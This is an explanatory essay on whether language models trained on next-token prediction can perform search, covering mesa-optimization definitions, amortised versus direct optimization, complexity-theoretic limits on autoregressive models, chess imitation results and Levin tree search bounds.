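# Can Next-Token Prediction Search and Solve Problems?

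## What prediction and search are, and what is in dispute

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, where its only task is to predict what comes next at every point. Solving a hard problem seems like a different activity. A hard problem usually has many candidate answers, nearly all of them bad, and the ordinary way to find a good one is search, which means generating alternatives, evaluating them against a goal, and using the results to decide what to try or choose. Training a model to predict text does not explicitly require search. Researchers disagree about whether search arises anyway, where in the system it would take place, and whether a good enough predictor needs it.

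### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are usually a common word or a fragment of a longer one. Call the tokens of a text x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that govern its computation, to make this sum as large as possible over the training text:

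Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term is high when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Researchers call the negative of this term the log loss, and they measure it in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is one bit if the model gave the token a probability of 1/2, three bits for a probability of 1/8, and zero for a probability of 1. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so if a textbook in the training data contains a faulty proof, the model lowers its loss by predicting the faulty proof.

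To make one prediction, a computer runs the text through the network once, from input to output, in what is called a forward pass. The network has a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below, and the top layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information moves only upwards during a pass. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, concludes that this puts a fixed limit on the number of consecutive steps in a single prediction, so a search that needs more steps cannot run within one forward pass.

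Generating text takes many passes. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, so the cap applies to each token separately. Beren Millidge (2022) notes in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that the tokens carry information from earlier passes to later ones. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a chain of thought, may get thousands of passes, compared with a handful if it answers at once.

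A model with only this training is a base model. If given an exam question, it will continue the text as such texts tend to go, perhaps with an answer, perhaps with the next question. Developers usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a scoring procedure rates them (for a mathematics problem, it may compare the final answer with the right one), and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible next step. The network and the sampling procedure stay the same, but the parameters now change in response to success, not only in response to existing text. Developers have used this method to train models to write out chains of thought, and *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) treats thinking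 as another action that a policy can select. Because the well-known assistants have had both kinds of training, their successes are weak evidence about what prediction alone can do.

### Search on a small puzzle

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each exactly once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a small example in which the goal is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search program first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 is still unused, and no operation on 3 and 10 gives 10. The program returns to the start and tries 2 × 3 = 6, but the remaining pair, 5 and 6, can't make 10 either. It returns to the start again and tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5, and these add up to 10.

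*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) names the parts of this process. A state is the set of numbers still available. A step replaces two of them with the result of an operation, and expanding a state means working out which new states one step can reach. A goal check compares the result with the target. Backtracking is going back to an earlier state after a dead end, and pruning is discarding a state without exploring it further. To decide what to explore first, a program can use a heuristic, which is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. One heuristic in the paper is the difference between the target and the sum of the numbers left.

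The number of options at each step is the branching factor. With N numbers available, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs and four operations for each, so a game with four numbers offers 24 options at the first step, 12 at the second and 4 at the last. Multiplying these gives 1,152 possible paths, the figure *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) reports. A computer can try them all in an instant, but the number grows exponentially. For six numbers, *ChainSearch* (2026) counts 30,965,760 ways to order the numbers, bracket them and choose the operations, including duplicates and invalid calculations.

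Many readers can see that 2 + 3 + 5 is 10 without building a tree of states or backtracking, because they have practiced small sums for years. Much of the dispute about language models is about how many problems can be solved this way, without search.

### The cure for Alzheimer's disease

Steven Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning and AGI safety*, suggested that a system trained only to predict hidden parts of its data might one day serve as a safe oracle, a machine that only answers questions. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments. Steiner granted that a good predictor of human language would understand a request for an Alzheimer's cure roughly as people intend it, but said that curing Alzheimer's is hard. If you train GPT-3 (then a hypothetical successor to OpenAI's GPT-2) on medical textbooks and ask it for a cure, Steiner wrote, "it will tell you what humans have said about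 curing Alzheimer's". Steiner thought that adding pictures or sensor data to the training would make the answer more detailed but still not produce a cure. Steiner called such a system an intuitive oracle, since its answers rest on associations already present in the data.

Steiner argued that a network could output the cure directly only if its learned model already contained something like a dimension for "cure for Alzheimer's". A more realistic route would take many logical steps, each narrowing the possibilities, which is a search. Steiner concluded that an AI that can provide the cure either performs an explicit search or has some internal state that performs one implicitly. This does not imply that predictors cannot find cures.

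Byrnes replied that such systems do search, and that search would become an essential part of them. In Byrnes's example, a capable system given the words "The proof of this theorem is" and some time would search through its mathematical concepts before completing the sentence. Byrnes also argued that prediction can go beyond what people know. In a second example, a journal article reports that a treated cell, under the microscope, appeared to be ____, and the system has to fill in the blank. A better understanding of biology improves its prediction, even once it understands biology better than any human. One could then ask it to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run.

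Steiner answered that even if the system in some sense understood the cure, it would still output the continuation with the highest probability under its training data, and that where human writing on a subject is unreliable, a better predictor would reproduce the unreliability more faithfully. The original objection was that association cannot discover the cure, whereas this one is that predicting text would not lead a system to output a cure it had discovered. Only the original objection is about search, so answering one does not answer the other.

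After the real GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous writer janus praised Steiner's comment for describing a crux, but disagreed with it. Janus thought that models like GPT probably already search internally to some extent, and would do so in more sophisticated ways as they grew. Janus added that they can also search explicitly in simulated chains of thought, and that if ordinary writing does not record the right sort of search, people can record or construct texts that do. Janus's most interesting reply is that the search may not be needed. A model trained on vast medical and other knowledge might learn better abstractions than humans have, and so reach in a single intuitive inference a cure for Alzheimer's that would take people many logical steps and much laboratory work. Finding the cure would then be like adding 2 + 3 + 5, which the model can do without search. Janus did not claim to know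 whether this is true of Alzheimer's, or how nearly the sum of human knowledge already implies a cure.

Steiner later admitted to having badly underestimated how useful simulating human reasoning in language would be, but still held that a model that produces a cure in one step is simulating something to produce it, and that this may well be an optimization process. This mattered to Steiner partly for safety reasons, since a deep search can turn up solutions that nobody expected or wanted. A human researcher with the same task would also want a laboratory. If the decisive facts are missing from all existing text, neither association nor searching in thought will supply them. A model could therefore fail to find a cure because it lacks evidence as well as because it can't search, so a puzzle such as Countdown, which includes all the information needed to solve it, is a clearer case for questions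 about search alone.

### Searching and having learned the answer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of internal search. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A system that gets good results without such a search is not an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm to do so; its designer did the searching. Similarly, a training procedure searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, but the trained network may or may not search through anything itself.

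Why would training ever produce a network that does? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose training can apply a total effort P, measured by how many times it cuts the space of possibilities in half, and the network will face N kinds of task, each of which needs its own solution. Effort spent on tuning ready-made responses has to cover all N kinds. Effort f(x) spent on building a search procedure buys x halvings on whatever task is at hand. Each task then receives

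(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P = 1,000 and a search procedure that provides 30 halvings uses up 200 of it. With a single kind of task, tuning alone gives 1,000 halvings, and adding search lowers the total to 830. With a thousand kinds of task, tuning alone gives each kind 1 halving, and adding search raises that to 30.8. Variety therefore favours search, and human writing is about as varied as training data gets. However, the model leaves out running time. A forward pass limits running time, and the same paper predicts that such a limit would favour heuristics worked out in advance over search.

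Part of the disagreement comes from what people picture when they hear the word "search". The alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022) in *What's General-Purpose Search*, complained that many picture only "babble and prune", in which a system generates complete candidate plans and rejects the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't work this way. The calendar is tight, so the planner looks for a free hour; shops are everywhere, so the location can wait; frozen food has to go home quickly, so the trip should be late in the day. Most of this reasoning deals with constraints and subproblems, and it rules out whole groups of possible plans without listing them. Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its input and output, as a process that takes any problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Such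 a process is retargetable, meaning that one can give it a new goal, and it can also give itself subproblems as goals.

Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that this is too broad. A standard formula that computes the best-fitting line through some data also takes in problems and returns solutions, but it does so without comparing alternatives. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to keep alternatives and their evaluation in the definition of search. But Wentworth's point still holds. The alternatives may be constraints or fragments of plans, so an investigator who looks inside a network only for complete candidate answers could miss the search.

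Millidge distinguishes two kinds of optimization by when the work is done. Direct optimization computes a response when a new situation arises, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves before each turn. Amortised optimization learns from many solved cases a function that maps a problem directly to a solution. Collecting the cases and learning from them takes a lot of work, but each later use takes only a forward pass, so the initial work is spread over all the uses. Amortised search is the same idea applied to problems that would otherwise require search. A chess program that searches needs the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas an amortised player has to be trained on millions of games.

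Even with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortised one would produce the best possible estimate of what solutions look like, given its data. Millidge applies this to the idea of asking a future GPT for a textbook from 2100 on how to make AI safe. The training data contains no such book, only people's speculation about what it might say, so a more accurate model would produce more accurate speculation. This is a more precise version of Steiner's second complaint, and it concerns a system that only amortises. Millidge accepts that training might produce a direct optimizer inside the network if solving the problem were the best way to predict the answer, but thinks that a fixed-length pass makes a powerful one difficult to build. Chain-of-thought prompting does elicit what Millidge calls a very basic form of direct optimization. Many practical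 systems combine the two approaches, using learned guesses to guide a search.

### Three tests for search

Definitions do not settle whether a particular system searches. Work on planning in game-playing agents suggests three tests that can:

- The alternatives that the system considers affect what it chooses.
- A larger search budget, in time, steps or samples, improves the result.
- The method works on unfamiliar problems.

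The tests about budget and unfamiliar problems come from Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They used reinforcement learning to train a general-purpose network on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in planning algorithm, but it solved 99 percent of test levels that were not used in training. It solved considerably more of the difficult levels when it could run for extra steps before the first move.

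Behaviour of this sort could still come from complicated learned heuristics, a possibility that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) wanted to exclude in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They trained simple classifiers to read from an agent of the same design, square by square, where it was going to push each box. The resulting maps showed the agent starting to plan routes, dropping them as infeasible and replacing them with longer ones. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the agent's moves changed to match. This is good evidence that a network can learn to search without anyone programming it to, but because the training rewarded success at the puzzle, it isn't evidence that next-token prediction leads to search.

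None of the tests is conclusive on its own. Taking more steps also improves long addition, which doesn't involve considering alternatives. Good heuristics carry over to new problems up to a point, and it is hard to tell what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Evidence from inside a network can also mislead. *Searching for Search* warns that a classifier that seems to detect a concept such as king safety in a chess network may be detecting something correlated with it, like the number of pieces on the board. The result also depends on what is tested. A network might fail on a single pass but succeed when it writes out its reasoning, or when another program samples and checks its answers. In that last case, the network and the program perform the search together.

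Some writers reject the distinction between search and good heuristics. Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned from examples to emulate a planning procedure almost perfectly. They prefer to measure planning by its effects. Another argument is that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot run an open-ended search in a forward pass, so whatever it does there must be a series of heuristics, some closer to search than others. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" (2023), a commentary on Millidge's essay, likewise treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum. There is probably no sharp line between them, but a system's place on the spectrum still matters in practice. Near the amortized end, its answers stay close to the solved cases it learned from, while near the direct end, more computation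 can produce better answers to problems that resemble none of those cases.

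## What a perfect text predictor would have to compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in 2023 that predicting text generally takes more intelligence than writing it. He was rejecting the common argument that a model trained to continue human text can at best become as capable as the people who wrote it. Text often records the outcome of a process much harder than writing the outcome down. A news story reports what happened that day, and the results section of a paper reports what an experiment showed. The author could observe these outcomes before writing about them, but a predictor would have to work them out from the preceding text. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make is also harder than making it, because it takes a detailed model of that person.

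### Hashes and prime factors

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a hash followed by its plaintext. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and the only known practical way to recover the text is to guess inputs and hash each one. Suppose each entry on a web page gives the hash of eight random lowercase letters, then the letters themselves. The writer can produce an entry in a fraction of a second by picking the letters and hashing them, but the predictor sees the hash first. If it knows only the format, its loss is log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, per letter and 37.6 bits for all eight. To bring that close to zero, it must recover the letters from the hash, which might take 26⁸, or about 209 billion, guesses. A computer can try that many, but not the roughly 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities for twenty letters. If the page gave the letters first, the predictor would only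 have to compute the function to predict the hash.

Yudkowsky mentioned a similar case involving prime numbers, which a commenter developed. RSA is an encryption method whose public keys contain the product of two large secret primes, and the internet has tutorials on generating such keys, with examples. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy. Recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer, and for products of several hundred digits, no published method finishes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A predictor that reads the product before the factors has to solve the whole factoring problem to predict the first prime, because it can then find the second by division. Yudkowsky said that GPT obviously won't be able to do this for primes of significant size.

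Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, however. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography. They did not name the affected systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. So the examples show what a predictor would need to do, but whether it could do so efficiently depends partly on mathematics that people are still discovering.

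### When predicting solutions amounts to solving

The argument can be made exact. Let q be the true distribution of texts and p the model's. The average log loss is then

H(q) + KL(q‖p)

where H(q), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself, and KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are the same. A perfect predictor therefore gives every continuation exactly the probability it really has.

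Suppose every text states a problem x and then a solution y, which some process produces with probability q(y | x). If we give the perfect predictor a problem and sample its answer one token at a time, the token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole solution, so the predictor also writes y with probability q(y | x). Its solutions are therefore correct as often as those in the text. In this sense a perfect predictor of solutions is a solver, whether or not anything inside it resembles a search. An imperfect predictor can also solve problems. If each problem has a single solution and the model's loss averages ε bits per solution, its average probability of writing the right one is at least 2^(−ε), so at a loss of one bit it solves at least half the problems on average.

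Steiner's second complaint was that a predictor would output what people are likely to write even if it could compute a more accurate answer. This doesn't apply here, because the likely continuation is the solution, though it still applies where the text is unreliable.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a later version of Yudkowsky's argument. In its example, a physics student interviews a professor, who thinks in silence before answering a question. To predict the professor's novel answer the first time it appeared, a model would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. That seems right, but the example only requires the model to match the professor. In the hash example, nobody ever solved the problem that the predictor faces. The author started with the solution and built the problem from it, so the predictor needs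 an ability that no author had.

### Text that defeats every efficient predictor

A perfect predictor may need more computation than anyone could supply. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that no fast test can tell from coin flips. If a page contains a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed, a predictor with unlimited time could run the generator on every possible seed. After a few hundred bits, normally only one seed would fit, and the predictor could then compute every remaining bit. Its average loss over the whole page would be at most 256 bits. A predictor that has to run in a reasonable time would have a loss of almost exactly one bit on each of the million.

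Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* explains why no fast predictor can guess the next bit of a pseudorandom generator's output noticeably better than chance. Any predictor can serve as a test if we let it guess a bit and check whether the guess was right. On coin flips, it is right half the time. If a fast predictor did noticeably better on the generator's output, it would distinguish that output from coin flips, which by definition no fast test can do.

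In 1982, Andrew Yao proved the converse, which is more surprising. He showed that a generator that passes just the next-bit test passes every efficient test. According to *Pseudo-Random Number Generators*, a set of Stanford notes, a generator passes the next-bit test if no algorithm within a given time limit can predict any bit from the bits before it with a probability that differs from 1/2 by ε or more. Yao's proof uses a series of strings that begin with bits from the generator and end with coin flips, each with one more generated bit than the last. A test that can tell the two ends of the series apart must also tell some pair of neighbours apart, at least slightly. Neighbours differ in only one bit, so one can use the test to guess that bit.

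Yao's theorem also implies that any regularity an efficient test can find in a text, however global, gives some efficient predictor an advantage over guessing on at least one next bit. But that advantage may be tiny. For a text of a million bits, the proof guarantees only a millionth of the test's advantage, which would hardly affect a model's training.

No one has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, either. If they do, then P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported in late November 2026 that the question was still open and that most computer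 scientists expect the two classes to differ. They also pointed out that even if P and NP do differ, AI could find shortcuts for the particular problems behind encryption.

### Easy to check, hard to continue

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of obstacle in text that, unlike random-looking bits, has a clear meaning. Autoregressive models, such as GPT, write one token at a time. The text in their proof consists of logical formulas, each followed by values for its variables that make it true. An example is "(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)", followed by 1101, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Anyone can quickly check that the values make the formula true. Deciding whether a long formula has any solution is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for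 every problem in NP.

Predicting a single token perfectly can require answering the SAT question of whether a formula has a solution. For any formula F, the longer formula "not A, or F", where A is a new first variable, always has a solution because A can be 0. But it has a solution that starts with 1 only if F has a solution. Given the longer formula, a perfect predictor will therefore assign the token 1 a probability above zero exactly when F has a solution.

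Lin and colleagues conclude that no autoregressive model can represent this distribution at every length if its parameters and its work per token grow only polynomially. Their proof assumes slightly more than P ≠ NP, so that the theorem holds even for parameters obtained with unlimited data and training. Approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is no easier. An exponentially large model could represent the distribution by looking up stored answers. The theorem concerns the worst-case formulas as length grows without limit, so it doesn't show that a given model will fail on formulas of a given length. Lin and colleagues don't know how common such distributions are.

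They also describe a way around this limit, which is to let the model write intermediate text that the loss does not score and the reader does not see. In outline, the model writes an assignment, writes a formula that the assignment satisfies, and then deletes the assignment. Each step is easy, yet the visible texts are the satisfiable formulas, a set that no ordinary autoregressive model of polynomial size can capture. Whoever wrote the hash page also started with the solution. Statisticians call the deleted part a latent variable. It must come before the visible text to be useful, and it makes the probability of a visible text harder to compute, because that now requires summing over exponentially many hidden texts.

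Lin and colleagues connect this with "self-talk", in which a language model writes an analysis before its next visible words, much like a chain of thought. The connection is limited because the theorem is about which texts a model can produce when it also chooses the problem. If someone else supplies the formula, a model that writes a polynomial amount of intermediate text is still a polynomial-time algorithm. Under the same assumption, no such algorithm solves SAT in the worst case, and hard instances may need exponentially many written steps.

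Much human writing has a feature in common with these formulas, in that it has survived a check. Mathematicians throw away the proofs that fail. Predicting what remains is different from predicting first drafts, and Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, study the difference formally. They start with a model that gives each text y the probability a(y), and a check b(y) that is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. The ideal distribution keeps the texts that pass, in their original proportions:

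g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z

where Z is the total probability of passing. Sampling from g token by token requires foresight even in simple cases. Suppose a model starts with A or B, each with probability 1/2, and that A leads to a forbidden word nine times in ten while B never does. Blocking the forbidden word when it comes up leaves A at 50 percent. Under g, A should have 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent, because most texts that start with A would have failed. The first token depends on how the rest could turn out.

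Kim and colleagues prove that if P differs from NP, then for some efficient model and efficient check, no efficient autoregressive model matches g exactly. As in the proof about formulas, the original model writes a problem and a candidate solution, and the check tests the candidate. The result doesn't rule out a useful approximation. Nor does it rule out the slower method of drawing from the original model until a text passes, which samples exactly from g but takes 1/Z attempts on average. Training a model to come closer to g reduces the number of attempts. A second theorem in the paper implies that a model within 3 bits of g, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, produces a passing text at least one time in eight.

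Even when a model's next-token probabilities are exactly right and easy to compute, its most probable complete text can be hard to find. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves this with a model built from a logical formula with m variables. The model first writes m random bits, which assign a value to each variable. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model stops, so that text has probability 2^(−m). If not, the model adds one of two extra symbols at random before it stops, which halves the probability of each resulting text. The most probable text is therefore a satisfying assignment, if there is one, so a method that always found the most probable text could solve SAT. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't help, because each of the first m bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Pachet and Roy also show that computing the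 probability that such a model stops at a given length is as hard as counting the formula's solutions. They connect these results to a familiar error, in which a language model asked for a line of exactly twelve syllables misses by one, but a proof about worst cases can't establish what causes that error.

### Learning chess from weak players

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether imitation limits a model to the level of its sources. Transformers with 50 million parameters were trained to predict the next character in records of human games from the chess website Lichess. They never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. To measure its strength, each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, losing any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five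 attempts. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

The improvement depended on how the researchers drew moves from the model. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable moves. At a temperature of 1 the program follows the model's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely move. The two successful models reached 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Suppose players find the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and choose each of six worse moves 10 percent of the time. A perfect predictor of these players would give the moves the same probabilities. Sampling from it would find the best move 40 percent of the time, but always taking the most likely move would find it every time. This works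 like a vote among the players, which helps when their mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity in its data. A vote can't correct a mistake that most players share, or find a move that hardly any of them consider.

The experiment shows that a model trained only to imitate can outperform its sources. It is weaker evidence that prediction can lead to new discoveries, since removing noise is enough to explain the gain.

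Zhang and colleagues also prove that without a lower temperature, a perfect predictor never scores higher than the best expert in its data. This is consistent with the hash example because the proof treats an expert as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers, given a question. For the hash page, that rule gives the right plaintext for every hash, which the person who wrote the page could not do. The predictor's score is therefore limited by the quality of the answers in the text, which can be far above the ability of the people who wrote them.

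### What the loss rewards and what training finds

A perfect predictor would have the lowest possible loss, and training may come nowhere near it. One reply to Yudkowsky uses the example of a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But if a trained player wins a third of its games, you can't infer anything about its ability from the difficulty of perfect play. Jan Kulveit, another critic, added that the human brain also has a prediction task with no upper limit, so what matters is how a system uses its limited resources.

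A limited system gains little from learning to invert hashes. If one document in a million contains a single eight-letter entry, learning to invert the hash would lower the average loss by less than 0.00004 bits per document. Improving the prediction of every token in a thousand-token document by a thousandth of a bit would lower that document's loss by one bit, over 26,000 times as much. Training also works by small adjustments that each have to reduce the loss a little, but a method that almost inverts a hash function predicts no better than chance. Where the same entries appear repeatedly, the model can memorise them instead.

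Most subjects are more like Byrnes's example of the treated cell, where each improvement in understanding lowers the loss, including improvements beyond what human experts know. Yudkowsky's argument is most persuasive for these subjects, though its logic is easier to see with hashes. But rewarding better predictions doesn't guarantee that a network of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, will reach that level of understanding.

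Text also records how people reach conclusions. The writer who gave the rock paper scissors example distinguished between asking a model for the outcome of a news story and asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. The first uses whatever the model has absorbed about news stories, including things no person knows. The second copies steps that lead people to correct conclusions, and those steps can work for the model for the same reasons. The writer expected the second to be more useful for most economically valuable tasks, at least until models come much closer to perfect prediction.

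## How much a good prediction shrinks a search space

A simple counting argument suggests that real predictors, which are far from perfect, should fail in any large search space. Singling out one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits of information, because each bit can at best halve the number that remain. N grows exponentially with the length of the solution. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ paths, or 66.4 bits, and a computer that tests a billion paths a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. Each further step multiplies that time by ten. A predictor gets its information from its training text, which doesn't contain the solution to a new problem and can't contain more than a negligible fraction of the possible paths. By this argument, the predictor would have to guess among the paths, which amounts to exhaustive search.

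The arithmetic is correct, but a predictor can have information about a solution it has never seen. It may give the right steps a much higher probability than chance would. Because the probabilities multiply along a path, a moderate advantage at each step becomes a very large one over twenty steps.

### Optimization power in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed a way to measure how small a target a process has hit. The score, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, getting the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. A one-in-a-million solution scores 19.9 bits, and finding the only working path among 10²⁰ scores 66.4 bits.

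These scores depend on what we take as chance. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the definition refers to "a million random tries" without explaining how to draw them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* specifies a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody intervenes. Yudkowsky had noticed a related effect in people. A human may see little achievement in a solution that a chimpanzee would never find, because the human gives it a high probability from the start.

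Commenters complained that the measure ignores how many attempts a process made. Yudkowsky replied to one of them that effort is a separate matter, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search may be easy for another. But the measure can be connected to effort if we use a predictor's own probabilities as the default distribution. The score of a unique solution is then the predictor's log loss on it, which determines how long a well-organized search will take.

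### Levin tree search

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues proved this for a search guided by a policy in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018). They also show that the obvious way to use a policy, expanding the most probable partial path first, can fail. Suppose the first step leads left or right with probability 1/2 each. The left branch never splits, so its path keeps a probability of 1/2 however long it gets. The right branch splits in two at every step, so the probabilities of its paths fall to 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A search that always picks the most probable path will follow the left branch forever and miss any solution further down on the right.

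Their method, Levin tree search, therefore also penalizes length. Each partial path is a node n. Its probability π(n) is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and its depth d₀(n) is the number of nodes from the starting point to n, inclusive. The search always expands the node with the smallest d₀(n)/π(n).

The proof that this works is short. Suppose the search reaches a solution whose cost is c. Cost only rises along a path, so every node expanded before then had a cost of at most c. Now take the nodes where the branches of the explored tree end. For each of these end nodes, d₀ is at most c times π. Every explored node lies on the way to some end node, so the number of explored nodes is at most the sum of the end nodes' depths, and hence at most c times the sum of their probabilities. No end node lies beyond another, so those probabilities add up to at most 1. The search therefore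 explores at most c nodes:

expansions ≤ d₀(n)/π(n) = d₀(n) · 2^L(n)

where L(n) is the policy's log loss on the solution, in bits. The cost is exponential in the log loss, and the size of the search space doesn't appear in the formula.

In the example with 10²⁰ paths, suppose a policy gives each right step a probability of 0.7. The whole solution then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250, which is a log loss of 10.3 bits. With d₀ = 21, the search needs at most about 26,000 expansions. If the policy gives each right step 0.9, the search needs at most 173. At 0.5, it needs at most 22 million, which a computer can still do easily if each expansion takes little compute.

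The limit rises sharply if the policy predicts even one step badly. If it gives 0.7 to nineteen of the steps but only 0.001 to the other, the limit goes from 26,000 to about 18 million. If it gave that step a probability of zero, the search would never find the solution. The bits also add up as solutions get longer, reaching 103 for a solution of 200 steps at 0.7 per step. Prediction makes the limit grow much more slowly, but the growth is still exponential unless the policy becomes more accurate as solutions get longer.

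Language models are policies, so the bound applies to them, with one forward pass for each expansion. But they are trained to lower average log loss, which differs from lowering average search time. Suppose a model has a loss of 0 bits on half of its problems and 40 bits on the other half. Its average loss is 20 bits, which corresponds to a factor of about a million. But the actual factor is 1 on the easy half and about 1.1 trillion on the hard half, so the average factor is about 550 billion. A model can have a good average loss and still guide search poorly on the problems that need it most.

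The bound is also too pessimistic for text because it uses the probability of a single path, while one proof can be written in many ways. If a thousand wordings each have a probability of one in a million, their total probability is one in a thousand. Orseau and colleagues show that drawing complete paths at random benefits from this total if the approximate length of a solution is known. They recommend tree search for problems with a single, well-hidden solution.

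### How tight the bound is

A limit on the number of expansions would tell us little if the real number were usually far lower. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, added a limit from below. For a policy whose probabilities at each node sum to exactly 1, the number of nodes that cost no more than the solution is at least

(1/(A − 1)) · (d(n)/(d̄ · π(n)) − 1)

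Here d(n) is the depth without counting the starting point, A is the largest number of options at any node, and d̄ is an average depth of the nodes just outside the explored region. In the example, this comes to at least about 130 expansions, so the two limits differ by a factor of about 200. The paper also cites an earlier theorem that, for any policy, there are sets of problems on which every search needs a number of expansions proportional to d/π in the worst case.

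*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) narrowed the gap. The original cost recounts the early part of a path for every branch that grows out of it. The new cost avoids this by summing 1/π over the nodes on the path. In the example, the search then needs more than 417 expansions and at most 4,175. The policy accounts for almost all of the difference between these numbers and 10²⁰.

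The 2023 paper also tested the method on the Rubik's cube. The program started with cubes a few turns from solved, learned from the solutions its own searches found, and moved on to harder cubes. Its policy combined many simple predictors, nearly all of which looked at just two of the cube's 20 movable pieces. The trained program solved all 1,000 test cubes with an average of 498 expansions. Its solutions averaged 82 moves, so it needed about six expansions per move, with 12 moves possible at each step. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so the program had almost certainly never seen the test cubes. This is a counterexample to the claim that a predictor can't find what it hasn't seen, though the program did not learn from human text.

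The same paper shows how much the search's success depends on the policy. Levin tree search with these simple predictors solved every 24-tile sliding puzzle in the test set, whereas an earlier version guided by a neural network solved fewer than 1 percent.

### Feedback before the end

So far, the search can check a path only at its end. Many problems give some indication earlier, which can reduce the number of steps needed. The 2024 paper gives the example of a tree that splits in two at each of 100 levels and has one solution among its 2¹⁰⁰ end points. Without further information, any search must try all of them in the worst case. Now suppose that 1,000 of the nodes at depth 50 are recognizably marked and that the solution lies below one of them. A program can find all the marked nodes and then search below each in turn. This takes about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ steps, or 2 × 10¹⁸ instead of 10³⁰, even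 though 999 of the marks are misleading.

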